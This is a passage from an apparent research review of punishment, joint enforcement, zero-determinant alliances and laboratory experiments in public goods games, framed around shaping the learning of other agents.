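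Christoph Hauert and colleagues argued in 2007 that punishers can establish themselves if participation is optional. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes the usual set-up, in which players who stay out get a fixed payoff, which could be 1.2 in the five-player game. This is better than the payoff when nobody contributes but worse than under widespread cooperation. When defectors take over, they get 1 each, so staying out becomes the better choice and spreads. The few who still take part then form small groups, in which each gets back more of its own contribution, and contributing becomes worthwhile again. Each turn of this cycle gives punishers another chance to take over, and they are harder for defectors to displace than other contributors are. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, found a similar effect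 with fines from an institution. Fines large enough to make both full cooperation and full defection stable in a compulsory game eventually lead to cooperation when people can opt out. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* combines opting out with competition between groups.

Roberts considers the assumptions behind opting out restrictive. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, raises a different problem, which is that many models of punishment leave out antisocial punishers, who defect and punish contributors. These punishers often take over when researchers add them to the models. Voluntary participation can still work despite antisocial punishers if players can see what kind of institution they would be joining.

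In pool punishment, which Karl Sigmund and colleagues analysed in 2010, punishers pay into a common fund before the game, and the fund fines defectors. Unlike the cost of peer punishment, this cost doesn't fade when everyone contributes. But anyone who hasn't paid into the fund is visible at once, even if there are no defectors, so the fund can also fine these second-order free-riders. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, note that earlier work found fining them critical for stable cooperation. In the laboratory study *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, people moved towards the pool once they could also punish second-order free-riders, but efficiency fell.

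Salahshour's model shows how such a fund can fail. Players in groups of nine can pay into a fund whose contents grow by a fixed factor. Part of the money is used to fine defectors, and the rest to fine contributors who haven't paid into the fund. The fund disappears if too little of the money, or almost all of it, goes to fining these non-payers. Defectors can run their own fund to fine contributors, and it wins when punishment is effective but the public good yields little. Returning unused money to the payers makes it easier for either kind of fund to get established.

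Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, change the public good instead. Their example is a hunt in which each hunter can block a fixed length of a circle, so doubling the number of hunters quadruples the area they surround. In their model, output is proportional to the number of contributors raised to an exponent. When the exponent is 1, contributors, defectors and punishers keep replacing each other, but when it is 1.8, punishers take over and stay. Ye and colleagues attribute this to everyone's payoff growing, which makes the fixed cost of punishing matter less until chance can outweigh it. But in their simulations, reproduction depends on the exponential of payoff, so only the absolute difference between two strategies' payoffs matters, however high both are. The disappearance of defectors probably does more to close that gap.

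Increasing returns would help a selfish shaper more directly. In the five-player game, the fifth contributor adds 0.4 to everyone's payoff if the exponent is 1 and about 0.65 if it is 1.2, so the shaper gains more by winning over the last defector. At 1.5 the fifth contributor adds 1.27, and a selfish learner would contribute without being shaped once the other four did, so the shaper would only have to get the group started.

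### When punishment pays for itself

In most models of punishment since Boyd and Richerson's, a fined defector earns less but doesn't change its behaviour during its lifetime. Krasnow and colleagues call this fitness reduction and contrast it with labour recruitment, in which the defector starts contributing to avoid further fines. Only labour recruitment resembles shaping, and it considerably weakens the case for second-order free-riding.

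Roberts worked out when recruitment repays a selfish punisher. Let u be the net cost of contributing, v what each other member gains from one contribution, p the cost of punishing and q the fine. Roberts assumes that a defector goes on contributing until it has spent as much on contributions as it lost in fines. A fine of q therefore produces q/u contributions, each worth v to the punisher, and punishing pays if

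p < qv/u.

In the five-player game, u is 0.6 and v is 0.4. Paying 1 to impose a fine of 3 produces five contributions and returns 2 to the punisher. A fine of 1 would return only 0.67, so a punisher whose target retaliates equally hard would lose money.

Roberts tested the condition with groups of three drawn from ten populations of 3,000 agents. Every agent started as a non-punishing defector, and punishing cost 1. Each cell below gives the predicted return on that cost, followed by the level of cooperation that evolved.

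| Return to each member per unit contributed | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5; 0.1% | 1; 0.2% | 1.5; 96% |
| 0.5 | 1; 1% | 2; 93% | 3; 95% |
| 0.67 | 2; 81% | 4; 93% | 6; 94% |

Cooperation took hold only where the return was above 1. With defectors that didn't respond to fines, it stayed near 1% even in the most favourable case. Cooperation also depended on repeated meetings, reaching 12% when each group met once on average and 93% when it met four times. Larger groups need a more productive public good. At a fine of 3, each member has to get back more than a quarter of a unit for every unit contributed, so a unit has to produce more than 0.75 in total in a group of three, more than 2 in a group of eight and more than 5 in a group of twenty.

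Roberts concludes that punishment can remove the social dilemma, but this holds only while each additional punisher increases cooperation. If one punisher is enough, everyone prefers that someone else do it. The share of non-punishers then settles at p/s, where s is the punisher's gain before costs. The same formula gives the probability of withholding in a volunteer's dilemma with two potential shapers. In the five-player example, it gives one half. Second-order free-riding was common in Roberts's main simulation but didn't destroy cooperation, as 46% of agents contributed without punishing and 48% did both.

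Krasnow and colleagues made punishment weaker and more personal. A punisher gives up 1 unit of payoff to take only 0.9 from the target, so it can't get ahead just by hurting rivals. Agents remember who has punished them and always contribute when one of those agents is in their group. An agent's rate of punishing can evolve to any value, separately from its rate of contributing. In one run with groups of five, agents evolved to punish free-riders about 20% of the time, so a free-rider had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the four others. In groups of 20, a rate of about 10% could sustain cooperation above 90%. When the researchers erased the agents' memory of who had punished them, punishment almost vanished.

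So little punishment was enough because each punishment can bring a large return. If a contribution gives each member 0.8 and two agents expect to meet 50 more times, a punisher can give up 1 and get back up to 40. It gets the full 40 only if the target would otherwise have kept free-riding and nobody else has punished the target. The model also favours punishment by assuming that agents treat one punishment as proof that the punisher will always punish them, and that contributors can't be punished.

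### Where shaping and punishment part ways

Roberts writes of punishers manipulating defectors into cooperating, which is close to a definition of shaping. But the defectors in that model follow a fixed rule and respond quickly, and in Krasnow and colleagues' model a single fine is enough. A naive learner takes small steps and may need to be punished many times. If each punishment costs the shaper 1 and the possible gain is 40, a shaper that had to punish 50 times would end up worse off. Most learning agents also explore at random, which can hide the effect of a punishment. Both models therefore support the idea that steering others can benefit the individual who does it, but they probably understate what it would cost with learning agents.

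How long shaping remains costly depends on the method. Oliver pointed out that rewarding cooperators costs more as more people cooperate, while punishing defectors costs less. Shaping through one's own play is more like punishment, because an agent that cleans only while others clean gives up nothing extra once they do. Incentive payments, like rewards, continue once the others cooperate. With four recipients, a lone payer that loses at least 0.2 per unit loses at least 0.8 a round for as long as it keeps paying. This gives the other agents a lasting reason to let it pay alone.

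Even an effective threat lowers the shaper's payoff if the other agents keep exploring. If each of four learners defects in 5% of rounds and each response lowers the shaper's payoff by 0.3, the shaper loses an average of 0.06 per round. If the learners hardly ever defect, the shaper may face the problem that Galan and Izquierdo found with metanorms. It gets almost no feedback on its response to defection, so continued learning could erode that response unnoticed until defection is advantageous again.

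Punishment has a clear advantage over withholding contributions when only one agent defects, because withholding hurts the whole group. Roberts gives this as one reason reciprocity breaks down beyond pairs. Suppose that a shaper in the five-player game contributes only if one particular defector does. The defector gains 0.6 by keeping its unit and loses 0.4 because the shaper keeps its own, so it continues to defect, and the three bystanders also lose 0.4 each. If two shapers made the same threat, the defector would lose 0.8, which is enough to make contributing the better choice. If a lone shaper can't tell who defected and matches the average contribution of the other four, each of them controls only a quarter of the shaper's unit, which is worth 0.1 to that agent. Direct incentives avoid this problem because the agent providing them can choose who receives them.

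A shaper has more ways than a punisher to keep the gain for itself. In Roberts's model, a recruited defector's contributions benefit the whole group equally. Krasnow and colleagues' punishers keep slightly more of the gain when groups keep changing, because the agents they have punished contribute whenever they meet again, while a bystander gains only if it is in the same group. Extortion lets a shaper keep much more, but on the river it would have to make the others' reward depend on who does the cleaning, which is difficult if it can only withhold its own work from everyone.

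### Shaping the other shapers

A learning-aware agent that shapes the group alone could also try to steer the other potential shapers by continuing only if they share the cost. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, shaping is worth 12 to each agent and costs 3. With two potential shapers, acting alone earns an agent 9, while splitting the cost earns it 10.5. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per episode, holding out for the split is better than acting alone only if the other agent gives in within about 15 episodes. A learner that needs hundreds of episodes to change its behaviour would be too slow. A learning-aware opponent might change faster, but it could also hold out for the same reason.

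Whether this only moves the problem up a level depends on what would happen without it. Suppose one of five agents is shaping alone at a cost of 3. Getting the other four to share equally saves it 2.4 and costs each of them 0.6. The recruiting agent keeps the whole gain, so recruitment is not another public good that others can free-ride on. The agent will recruit the other four if doing so costs it less than 2.4, though they have an incentive to resist.

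If shaping is worth only 2 to each agent, nobody shapes alone, but each gains 1.4 if all five share the cost. Everyone benefits from this arrangement regardless of who organizes it, so each agent would prefer to leave the organizing to another. This is another free-rider problem, but it may be easier than the original one, because one agent will organize the sharing alone if doing so costs less than 1.4. If it costs more, the agents need to share that cost too, and they again face the question of who will organize the sharing.

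Models of punishment stop this regress by using the same behaviour to enforce both cooperation and punishment. A punishment pool uses contributions to fine both defectors and non-contributors, so it needs no separate fund to enforce payment. In Axelrod's model, the same vengefulness leads agents to punish both defectors and those who fail to punish them. Both solutions require agents to see who fails to enforce. A missing payment to a fund is easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether an agent is cleaning to influence others or out of habit. Shapers could more easily hold one another accountable for incentive payments, if those payments are public.

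Enforcers can also hold off punishing until enough others are ready to join in, as Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. Roberts objects that if everyone can agree to punish, they could agree to cooperate in the first place. But punishers don't need everyone's agreement, and neither do shapers. Suppose shaping takes effort worth 3 and benefits each of five agents by 2. Two of them can split the effort and gain 0.5 each, even if the other three contribute nothing and gain 2 each.

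## Models of joint shaping: when it pays several shapers to act together

Agents can gain by sharing work that would be a loss for one agent alone, as did the two agents that shared an effort of 3 and gained 0.5 each. The total effort was fixed in that example, but suppose instead that shaping effort comes in units. Each unit takes 1 from its supplier's payoff and adds a to the payoff of every agent in the group, including the supplier. If a is below 1, an agent acting alone loses on every unit. A coalition of s agents that adds up its members' payoffs receives s·a from each unit, so it gains by acting when s·a exceeds 1.

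### How large the coalition has to be

With five agents and a = 0.4, the incentives are the same as in the five-player public goods game. Payoffs from here on are gains over what each agent gets if nobody contributes. If two agents contribute one unit of effort each, they each get 0.8 back and so lose 0.2. If three contribute, all five agents get 1.2. Each contributor then gains 0.2 after subtracting its own effort, while each of the two outsiders gains the full 1.2.

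If one of the three shapers leaves, the other two can no longer profit, so they stop shaping and the leaver's gain falls from 0.2 to zero. If an outsider joins, its gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Since neither gains by switching, joint shaping is stable here, and two of the five agents free-ride on it permanently.

Economists use the same rule for climate treaties. *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) gives the size of a stable coalition as the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, which here is 1/a, or 2.5. In these models, each country first decides whether to join, and the coalition then does whatever maximises its members' total payoff. If one of the three members leaves, the other two stop acting because acting would now lower their total payoff, not to punish the one that left.

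| Return to each agent per unit (a) | Size of stable coalition | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Group's total gain | Total if all five took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 5 | 0.2 | no outsiders | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 10 |

When each unit is worth more, it takes fewer agents to make acting worthwhile, and the group misses more of the possible gain. Economists call this the paradox of international agreements.

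The rule also doesn't determine which three agents join. There are ten possible trios, and every agent would rather be outside. If the agents decide independently and all behave alike, one equilibrium is for each to join with a probability of about 31%. Three or more then join only 18% of the time, and each agent's expected gain is 0.11, less than even a member of a stable coalition gets. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a single agent who joins alone changes nothing.

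Okada's remedy lets members pay newcomers and forbids anyone who has joined to leave. With three members, adding a fourth would raise the four agents' joint gain from 1.8 to 2.4. If each member pays the newcomer 0.25, the members get 0.35 each and the newcomer gets 1.35, so all four are better off. A similar deal brings in the fifth agent, which can ask for even more because it was getting 1.6 outside. Every agent therefore has a reason to hold out and join last. But Okada shows that there is an equilibrium in which patient agents don't hold out. In it, the others go ahead without a holdout only if none of them will be worse off once it joins, and in that case the holdout can't gain by waiting.

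If agents are less patient, Okada shows that everyone still eventually joins, provided that each new member adds to the joint gain. The five-agent example does not meet this condition at the start, because two members achieve no more than one, so the first three may never form a group. Okada also assumes that members keep their agreement. He points out that "self-enforcing" in this literature describes only the decision to join, and that some unspecified outside mechanism enforces the agreement itself.

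### Enforcing payoffs in a repeated game

Joint shapers could also make their effort depend on what the outsiders do. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how much a single player can achieve this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using what they called a zero-determinant strategy forces the two players' average payoffs into a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. In a group, the relation is

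π_others = s · π_own + (1 − s) · l

where π_own is the player's own average payoff over a long game and π_others is the average payoff of everyone else. The slope s sets how closely the others' payoff follows the player's. The baseline l is what everyone gets if they all use the same strategy.

The player's probability of cooperating in the next round is its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus a constant φ times the amount by which the others' payoff in the last round fell short of the target relation. A shortfall therefore raises the probability, and an excess lowers it. The player's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the shortfalls and excesses cancel out over a long game. After M rounds, the average deviation from the target is at most 1/(φM).

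A lone player's control is limited because its probability of contributing must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose one player in the five-player game wants to fix the others' average payoff at l (a slope of 0). After contributing, it can only become less likely to contribute, so the others must never receive less than l in such a round. If it was the only contributor, they got 0.4 each, so l can't be above 0.4. After withholding, it can only become more likely to contribute, so the others must never receive more than l. If all four of them contributed, they got 0.6 each, so l can't be below 0.6. No value of l satisfies both conditions. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, likewise found that a lone player can fix the others' payoff only when the group is small or the public good returns little.

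### What an alliance adds

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the theory to groups and to alliances, and Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, set it out with proofs. If k of n players use the same zero-determinant strategy, the relation holds between the allies' average payoff and the outsiders' average payoff, even if the outsiders form an alliance of their own. The slope changes to

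s_A = (s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k)

and must lie between −1/(n − k) and 1. Unless the slope is exactly 1, the baseline must lie between what everyone gets when nobody cooperates and what everyone gets when all do, here 0 and 1. Within these limits, a larger alliance can enforce a wider range of relations. For the five-player game, their formulas give these results:

| Number of allies | Values at which they can fix the outsiders' average | Smallest share of the allies' gain they can hold outsiders to |
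|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | any share, down to zero |

Three allies can guarantee the outsiders an average of 1, the payoff from full cooperation. If the two outsiders never contribute, each ally contributes 83% of the time and averages only 0.17. If the outsiders always contribute, the allies do too, and all five players get 1.

To have this much control, the alliance must make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, where r is the total return on one unit. In the example, r is 2, so half the group is enough. The allies here randomise their moves separately. *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems* (2020) considers allies that move first and always make the same move, which gives smaller alliances some control. In a group of 100 with r = 2, fixing the outsiders' payoff at some value takes 26 such allies,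 compared with 34 that randomise separately.

Hilbe and colleagues distinguish alliances by how they use their control. A fair alliance has a slope of 1, so its members and the outsiders get the same average payoff. One fair strategy, proportional tit-for-tat, cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of other players who cooperated in the last round. A generous alliance takes the payoff from full cooperation as its baseline and bears more than its share of any shortfall. An extortionate alliance takes the payoff from no cooperation as its baseline and lets outsiders have only a fraction of what its members gain.

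In simulated groups of seven, Hilbe and colleagues set alliances of each type against outsiders with random strategies. Extortionate alliances outearned outsiders by the most, but once alliances were big enough, the generous ones earned the most overall. Fair and extortionate allies retaliated against defectors, which also hurt their allies. A selfish alliance may therefore do best by being somewhat generous, though the outsiders in these simulations did not learn.

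Alliances have much less power in the volunteer's dilemma. In the earlier example with a gain of 12 and a cost of 3, the fifth agent can shape the group alone and get 9 even if the other four form an alliance. An extortionate alliance can therefore gain at most a third more than that outsider.

### From fixed strategies to learners

A zero-determinant strategy enforces a relation between payoffs without changing during the game, whereas a shaper has to change what the others learn. The enforced relation involves the outsiders' average payoff, so it can hold even when each outsider earns more by withholding. Naive learners would then keep withholding.

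Allies who play proportional tit-for-tat contribute more when an outsider contributes, then respond to one another's contributions as well. The table gives the long-run effect of one outsider switching from never to always contributing in the five-player game.

| Allies using proportional tit-for-tat | Extra units per round from the allies | Change in the outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
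| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 |

All four alliances enforce equal average payoffs, but only the one with four members gives a naive learner a reason to contribute. More generally, an alliance gives a naive learner this reason only if the number of outsiders is smaller than r.

A harsher rule needs fewer allies. As in the earlier example, two agents can make contributing worthwhile for a defector by withholding whenever it does. If the two allies contribute only after rounds in which all three outsiders contributed, the same threat applies to every outsider. Cooperation is hard to start under this rule, because the first outsider to contribute gets nothing back until the other two contribute as well.

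Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) come closer to shaping in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, where they held one player's zero-determinant strategy fixed while its co-players adapted. The larger the group, the less that player could do to promote cooperation, whichever strategy it used. In separate simulations where successful strategies spread through a population, generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while groups of eight ended up with defectors or extortioners. Like the arithmetic above, these results suggest that a lone shaper loses influence as the group grows, but adaptation by mutation and selection is only a rough stand-in for a learning algorithm.

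*Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) studies games in which future rounds count for less or the game may end after any round. It shows that players can enforce a given relation between payoffs only if the future matters enough, and that their first move affects whether they can. Shapers face a similar limit because the others need time to learn.

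### When an ally secretly does less

Joint shaping seems to need just enough shapers to make the effort worthwhile, and agreement on what to steer the group towards. The shapers must also be able to see each other's effort, agree on who does what, and hold each other to that agreement. An ally that secretly cuts its effort tests each of these conditions.

In the coalition of three, a member that leaves openly ends up with nothing because the others stop too. If it secretly withholds its unit of effort while the others continue, it gets 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the others lose 0.2 each. Being indispensable therefore gives a member a reason to keep contributing only if the others would notice when it stops. If rewards lose 1% of their value per episode, a member gains overall from cheating once it goes unnoticed for about 29 episodes, even if the coalition then collapses permanently.

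A smaller cut is harder to deter. If one member supplies only half a unit, it gets 0.5 and the other two break even. If the cut is smaller than that, the others still gain by continuing, so they may tolerate it even when they can see it. Adding a fourth member as a reserve makes free-riding even harder to deter, because any member can then leave openly and get 1.2 while the other three continue. At this return, the coalition can't both withstand accidents and give every member a reason to stay.

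The allies' agreement on a target can also hide cheating. Hilbe and colleagues prove that an alliance enforces a linear relation only if all its members use the same slope. Their baselines may differ, in which case the alliance enforces the average baseline. Suppose that three allies have promised the outsiders an average payoff of 1, and one secretly lowers its own baseline to 0.4. The outsiders' average payoff is then fixed at 0.8 instead. If the outsiders never contribute, the cheating ally contributes 40% of the time instead of 83% and its payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.4, while its two partners' payoffs drop to zero. If the cheating ally stopped contributing altogether, its slope would also change, and the outsiders' average payoff would depend on their own actions.

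When an ally's strategy is random, seeing its moves may not be enough to tell whether it is cheating. Distinguishing an ally that contributes 80% of the time from one that contributes 70% takes roughly 110 rounds, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a cheat. On the river, where steering looks like habitual cleaning, an ally can also stop adjusting to the learners without cleaning any less.

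Taking turns makes cheating easier to trace. If the five agents rotate through the ten possible trios, each serves in three turns out of five and gains 0.6 per turn on average. When an agent skips its duty, the group sees only two units instead of three and may not know who skipped. But if only one agent cheats, it is on duty in every turn that falls short, and after enough turns it is the only agent who was on duty in all of them. Rotation makes shaping harder because the learners have to meet the same response whoever is on duty. A fixed division of labour avoids this problem, and two SHAPER agents can come to divide roles between them, but one may then carry more of the effort.

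Allies could make up for poor visibility by each putting down a deposit that they forfeit if the others catch them cheating. To deter cheating, the deposit has to exceed 0.6/d, where 0.6 is the gain from cheating for an episode and d is the chance of being caught in that episode. If d is 0.5, the deposit has to exceed 1.2. A loyal ally gets its deposit back, so this costs it less than paying into a punishment pool would. Someone still has to hold the deposits and judge who cheated, and that work may itself be a public good.

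Reserving some of the gains for members can draw in outsiders, but it doesn't stop members from withholding their contributions. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2019) models coalitions whose members share a fraction of the benefit among themselves, while the rest reaches everyone. In the five-agent example, both outsiders would join once the reserved fraction exceeded 37.5%. But a member that withheld its unit would still collect a member's share. With all five inside, it would get 1.6 by withholding and 1 by contributing, whatever fraction was reserved.

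### Alliances that exploit outsiders

So far, outsiders have benefited without contributing. An extortionate alliance can reverse this. Suppose that three allies hold each of the two outsiders to a quarter of what each ally gains. If both outsiders always contribute, each ally needs to contribute only about 35% of the time. The allies then get 0.87 each and the outsiders 0.22 each, whereas in the ordinary coalition of three, members got 0.2 each and outsiders 1.2. The group's total is about 3 in both cases, compared with 5 if everyone contributed.

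The outsiders can refuse to contribute, but if both refuse, they and the allies all get nothing. Zero is the lowest payoff an agent that withholds can get in this game. Payoffs can fall lower in other games, and SHAPER's partner in the Coin Game ended up well below zero.

Naive learners would probably not give in. If only one outsider contributes, it loses 0.39 and the other gains 0.61. The two outsiders therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma, in which naive learners tend to end up both defecting. The alliance would collect something only if it steered each outsider separately, for example by paying for contributions, or if the outsiders acted together.

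In a two-player game there is nobody else to free-ride on, and people sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate strategies by the end averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned. Hilbe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against both. Players who believe an extortioner might back down have a reason to hold out, and so would a learning-aware outsider facing shapers that are still learning.

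Extortion also gives allies a reason to exclude newcomers, whereas an ordinary coalition welcomes anyone willing to share the effort. If an outsider became the fourth ally, its payoff would rise from 0.22 to 0.69, but the three existing allies would each drop from 0.87 to 0.69. Excluded agents might form their own alliance, but if both sides use extortionate strategies, each side's payoff must be a fraction of the other's, which is possible only if everyone gets zero.

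## Experiments with people: who pays to enforce cooperation

Economists, sociologists and psychologists have put people in many of the situations that the models describe, with real money at stake. The participants must decide whether to pay for enforcement that would benefit everyone, although they don't steer learning algorithms.

In Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, Japanese participants could pay into a common fund used to fine whoever gave least to the public good. People paid into the fund, and cooperation rose. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans, and the main results held. The Americans trusted each other more than the Japanese participants did and cooperated more when there was no fund. Yamagishi had also expected the two countries to differ in how much people paid for sanctions, but they didn't.

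In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let members of four-person groups punish each other directly, by paying 1 to take 3 from another member. They reshuffled the groups so that no two people met again, which meant a punisher couldn't gain from any change in the target's behaviour. Many people punished anyway. Cooperation flourished when punishment was possible but broke down without it.

### What people gained by not punishing

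In a single round, a punisher earns less than a contributor who doesn't punish, but over a longer game the gap depends on how the targets react. In one experiment, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player could pay 1 to make the other lose 4. Punishment usually failed to restore cooperation and sometimes set off further punishment, and the people who punished least tended to earn the most. Punishing may not explain all of that difference, because someone with an uncooperative partner both earns less and has more to punish. The experiment also can't test whether people free-ride on someone else's punishment, because a two-player game has no bystanders.

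Experiments in which one punisher is enough for the whole group are closer to the shaper's problem. Andreas Diekmann and Wojtek Przepiorka have run several. They give the example of a neighbour whose loud music will stop after one complaint, though everyone in the building would rather someone else complained. Przepiorka (2013), in *Replication data*, documents an early test with 120 students in Zurich. Cooperation persisted even though only some participants punished, and when punishing cost one member less than the others, groups tacitly left it to that member.

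### Does the cheapest punisher carry the load?

In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) gave one member of each group of four the chance to steal half of what each of the other three had. Each victim then decided independently whether to pay to reclaim the money. One payment restored everybody's money, and any further payments were wasted. The groups changed after each of 30 rounds. From round 16 on, a thief who had to return the money also paid a penalty.

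In some groups, a victim's share of the stolen money was more than the cost of reclaiming it, which made the decision a volunteer's dilemma. In others, the cost was higher than the share, so a selfish victim would never pay. The researchers also varied whether all victims faced the same cost or one faced a slightly lower cost.

| Cost of reclaiming | Victims' costs | At least one victim paid | Exactly one paid | Theft once there was a penalty |
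|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the victim's share | Equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Below the victim's share | One lower | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Above the victim's share | Equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Above the victim's share | One lower | 60% | 53% | 41% |

When costs differed, the victim with the lowest cost did most of the paying. The difference helped the group, as victims recovered the money more often, wasted fewer payments and suffered less theft than when costs were equal. For equal costs below the share, the volunteer's dilemma formula predicts that somebody pays 65% of the time, close to the observed 73%.

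The results in the bottom half of the table are harder to explain by self-interest. Selfish victims would have let every thief keep the money, yet somebody paid in 44% of cases when costs were equal. When one victim had a lower cost, that person usually paid, even at a net loss. The victims seem to have treated the person with the lowest cost as the one who ought to act.

*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) tested whether people still settle on one punisher in larger groups. It used a similar game with 252 students and either two or five victims. A thief took 50 from each victim. Reclaiming the money cost any victim 25 in the equal groups, while in the unequal groups it cost one victim 25 and the others 35. The percentages below show how often a victim paid in the 15 rounds without a penalty, counting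 only the lower-cost victim in the unequal groups.

| Victims | Costs | Predicted | All 15 rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 5 | Equal | 16% | 24% | 23% |
| 2 | One lower | 100% | 88% | 90% |
| 5 | One lower | 100% | 73% | 84% |

With equal costs, each person paid less often in the larger groups, but the groups as a whole didn't recover the money significantly less often. With unequal costs, the people with higher costs almost never paid. The person with the lower cost took longer to accept the job of paying when there were five victims, but by the last five rounds the two group sizes no longer differed significantly. Przepiorka and Diekmann found this learning effect only when they went back over the data, and they say further experiments need to confirm it.

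In Diekmann's 1993 experiment, by contrast, students in groups of five didn't rely on the member with the lowest cost. They chose once, without feedback, and the difference in cost was a tenth of what the good was worth to each of them. Here the difference was a fifth, and people had 15 rounds to notice it. Either change could explain the better coordination.

We can also roughly estimate from the figures whether non-punishers earned more. A victim who pays 25 to recover 50 ends up 25 better off than if the money had stayed stolen. If victims with equal costs decided independently at the rates in the table, one who held back ended up better off by an average of 23.5 with two victims and 33 with five. Holding back therefore made little difference with two victims but earned about a third more with five.

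In the unequal pairs, the victim with the higher cost could hold back and gain 44 on average, while the victim with the lower cost gained 25 by paying. Paying was still the best choice for the victim with the lower cost, who would have gained almost nothing by waiting. The payments evened out in the experiment because the researchers drew the roles again every round. If one shaper always needed the least effort, it might have to do the shaping indefinitely.

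Unequal ability seems to help outside the laboratory too. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help if another person was present, but trained nurses were as likely to help as people who were alone.

These results depend on one person being able to enforce cooperation alone. Przepiorka and Diekmann note that in linear public goods games, arbitrary differences between people have made groups less efficient. Diekmann and Przepiorka add that differences in punishment costs seem to coordinate people less well when punishment is a matter of degree, unless they can talk. If shaping a group takes a little effort from many agents, having one especially capable shaper may not determine who makes that effort.

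The victims also got their money back immediately, so even a shaper with the lowest cost has more reason to hesitate than they did.

### Leaders paid by their followers

A group can also pay someone to enforce cooperation. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, put 270 Japanese students into groups of six, each with five followers and a leader chosen at random. In each of 15 rounds, every follower received 100 tokens and could contribute all of them or none. A contribution returned 40 tokens to each follower, including the contributor, so withholding left a follower 60 tokens better off. The leader had a separate 100 tokens and gained nothing from the public good.

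Each follower then chose whether to give the leader a further 20 tokens. The leader, who also had 20 tokens of their own for this stage, could spend any of these tokens on punishment and kept the rest. Every 20 tokens spent took 40 from a follower. In 18 comparison groups, the followers couldn't support the leader, who instead got a fixed 120 tokens each round, as much as full support would have provided.

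Leaders in the comparison groups always had plenty to spend, but they punished less. They could gain nothing by punishing, whereas a leader who depended on followers could use punishment to secure more support. Average contributions didn't differ significantly between the two set-ups, but the groups with follower support tended to do either very well or very badly. Contributions averaged more than 80% in 8 of those 27 groups and in none of the 18 comparison groups.

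Ozono and colleagues then sorted the leaders by whom they punished:

| Leaders punished | Number of leaders | Average lead over followers' earnings, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both those who withheld contributions and those who withheld support | 10 | 5.2 |
| Only those who withheld contributions | 7 | 18.8 |
| Only those who withheld support | 5 | 42.8 |

The ten leaders who punished both kinds of free-riding got more support and more contributions than either of the other groups of leaders, and their followers earned the most. Leaders who punished only for the good of the group ran short of money, because a leader without support has only 20 tokens and it takes 40 to make one follower worse off for withholding. Spending 20 tokens takes 40 from a follower, who saves 60 by withholding. Even a leader with full support can deter at most three followers.

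Paying the leader also creates a danger, because the leader can earn just as much when followers contribute nothing. If all five followers contribute and support the leader, and the leader never has to punish, each follower ends the round with 200 tokens and the leader with 220. If they support the leader but contribute nothing, each follower ends with only 100, but the leader still has 220. A selfish leader in this design cares about contributions only if they make followers more willing to give support. Leaders who punished only non-supporters earned about as much as those who also punished non-contributors, which Ozono and colleagues call a risk of tyranny. A group that paid an agent for shaping could run the same risk unless the payment depended on how well the whole group did.

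The comparison between types of leader doesn't establish cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign people to punish in a particular way, and a leader with generous followers could afford more kinds of punishment. The comparison between groups with and without follower support is stronger, because the researchers controlled that difference.

Ozono and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman in which leaders achieved high cooperation without any support from followers. Some of the participants knew each other, so leaders may have considered their reputations when they punished. Anonymous agents that never meet again outside the game would have no reputation to protect.

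### Which free-riders to fine first

In 2017 Ozono and colleagues replaced the leader with a fixed rule. Groups of four played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens. Each person also had 9 tokens to keep or pay into a punishment fund. The rule used the fund to take as much as possible from the worst offender, then from the next worst, until the fund ran out.

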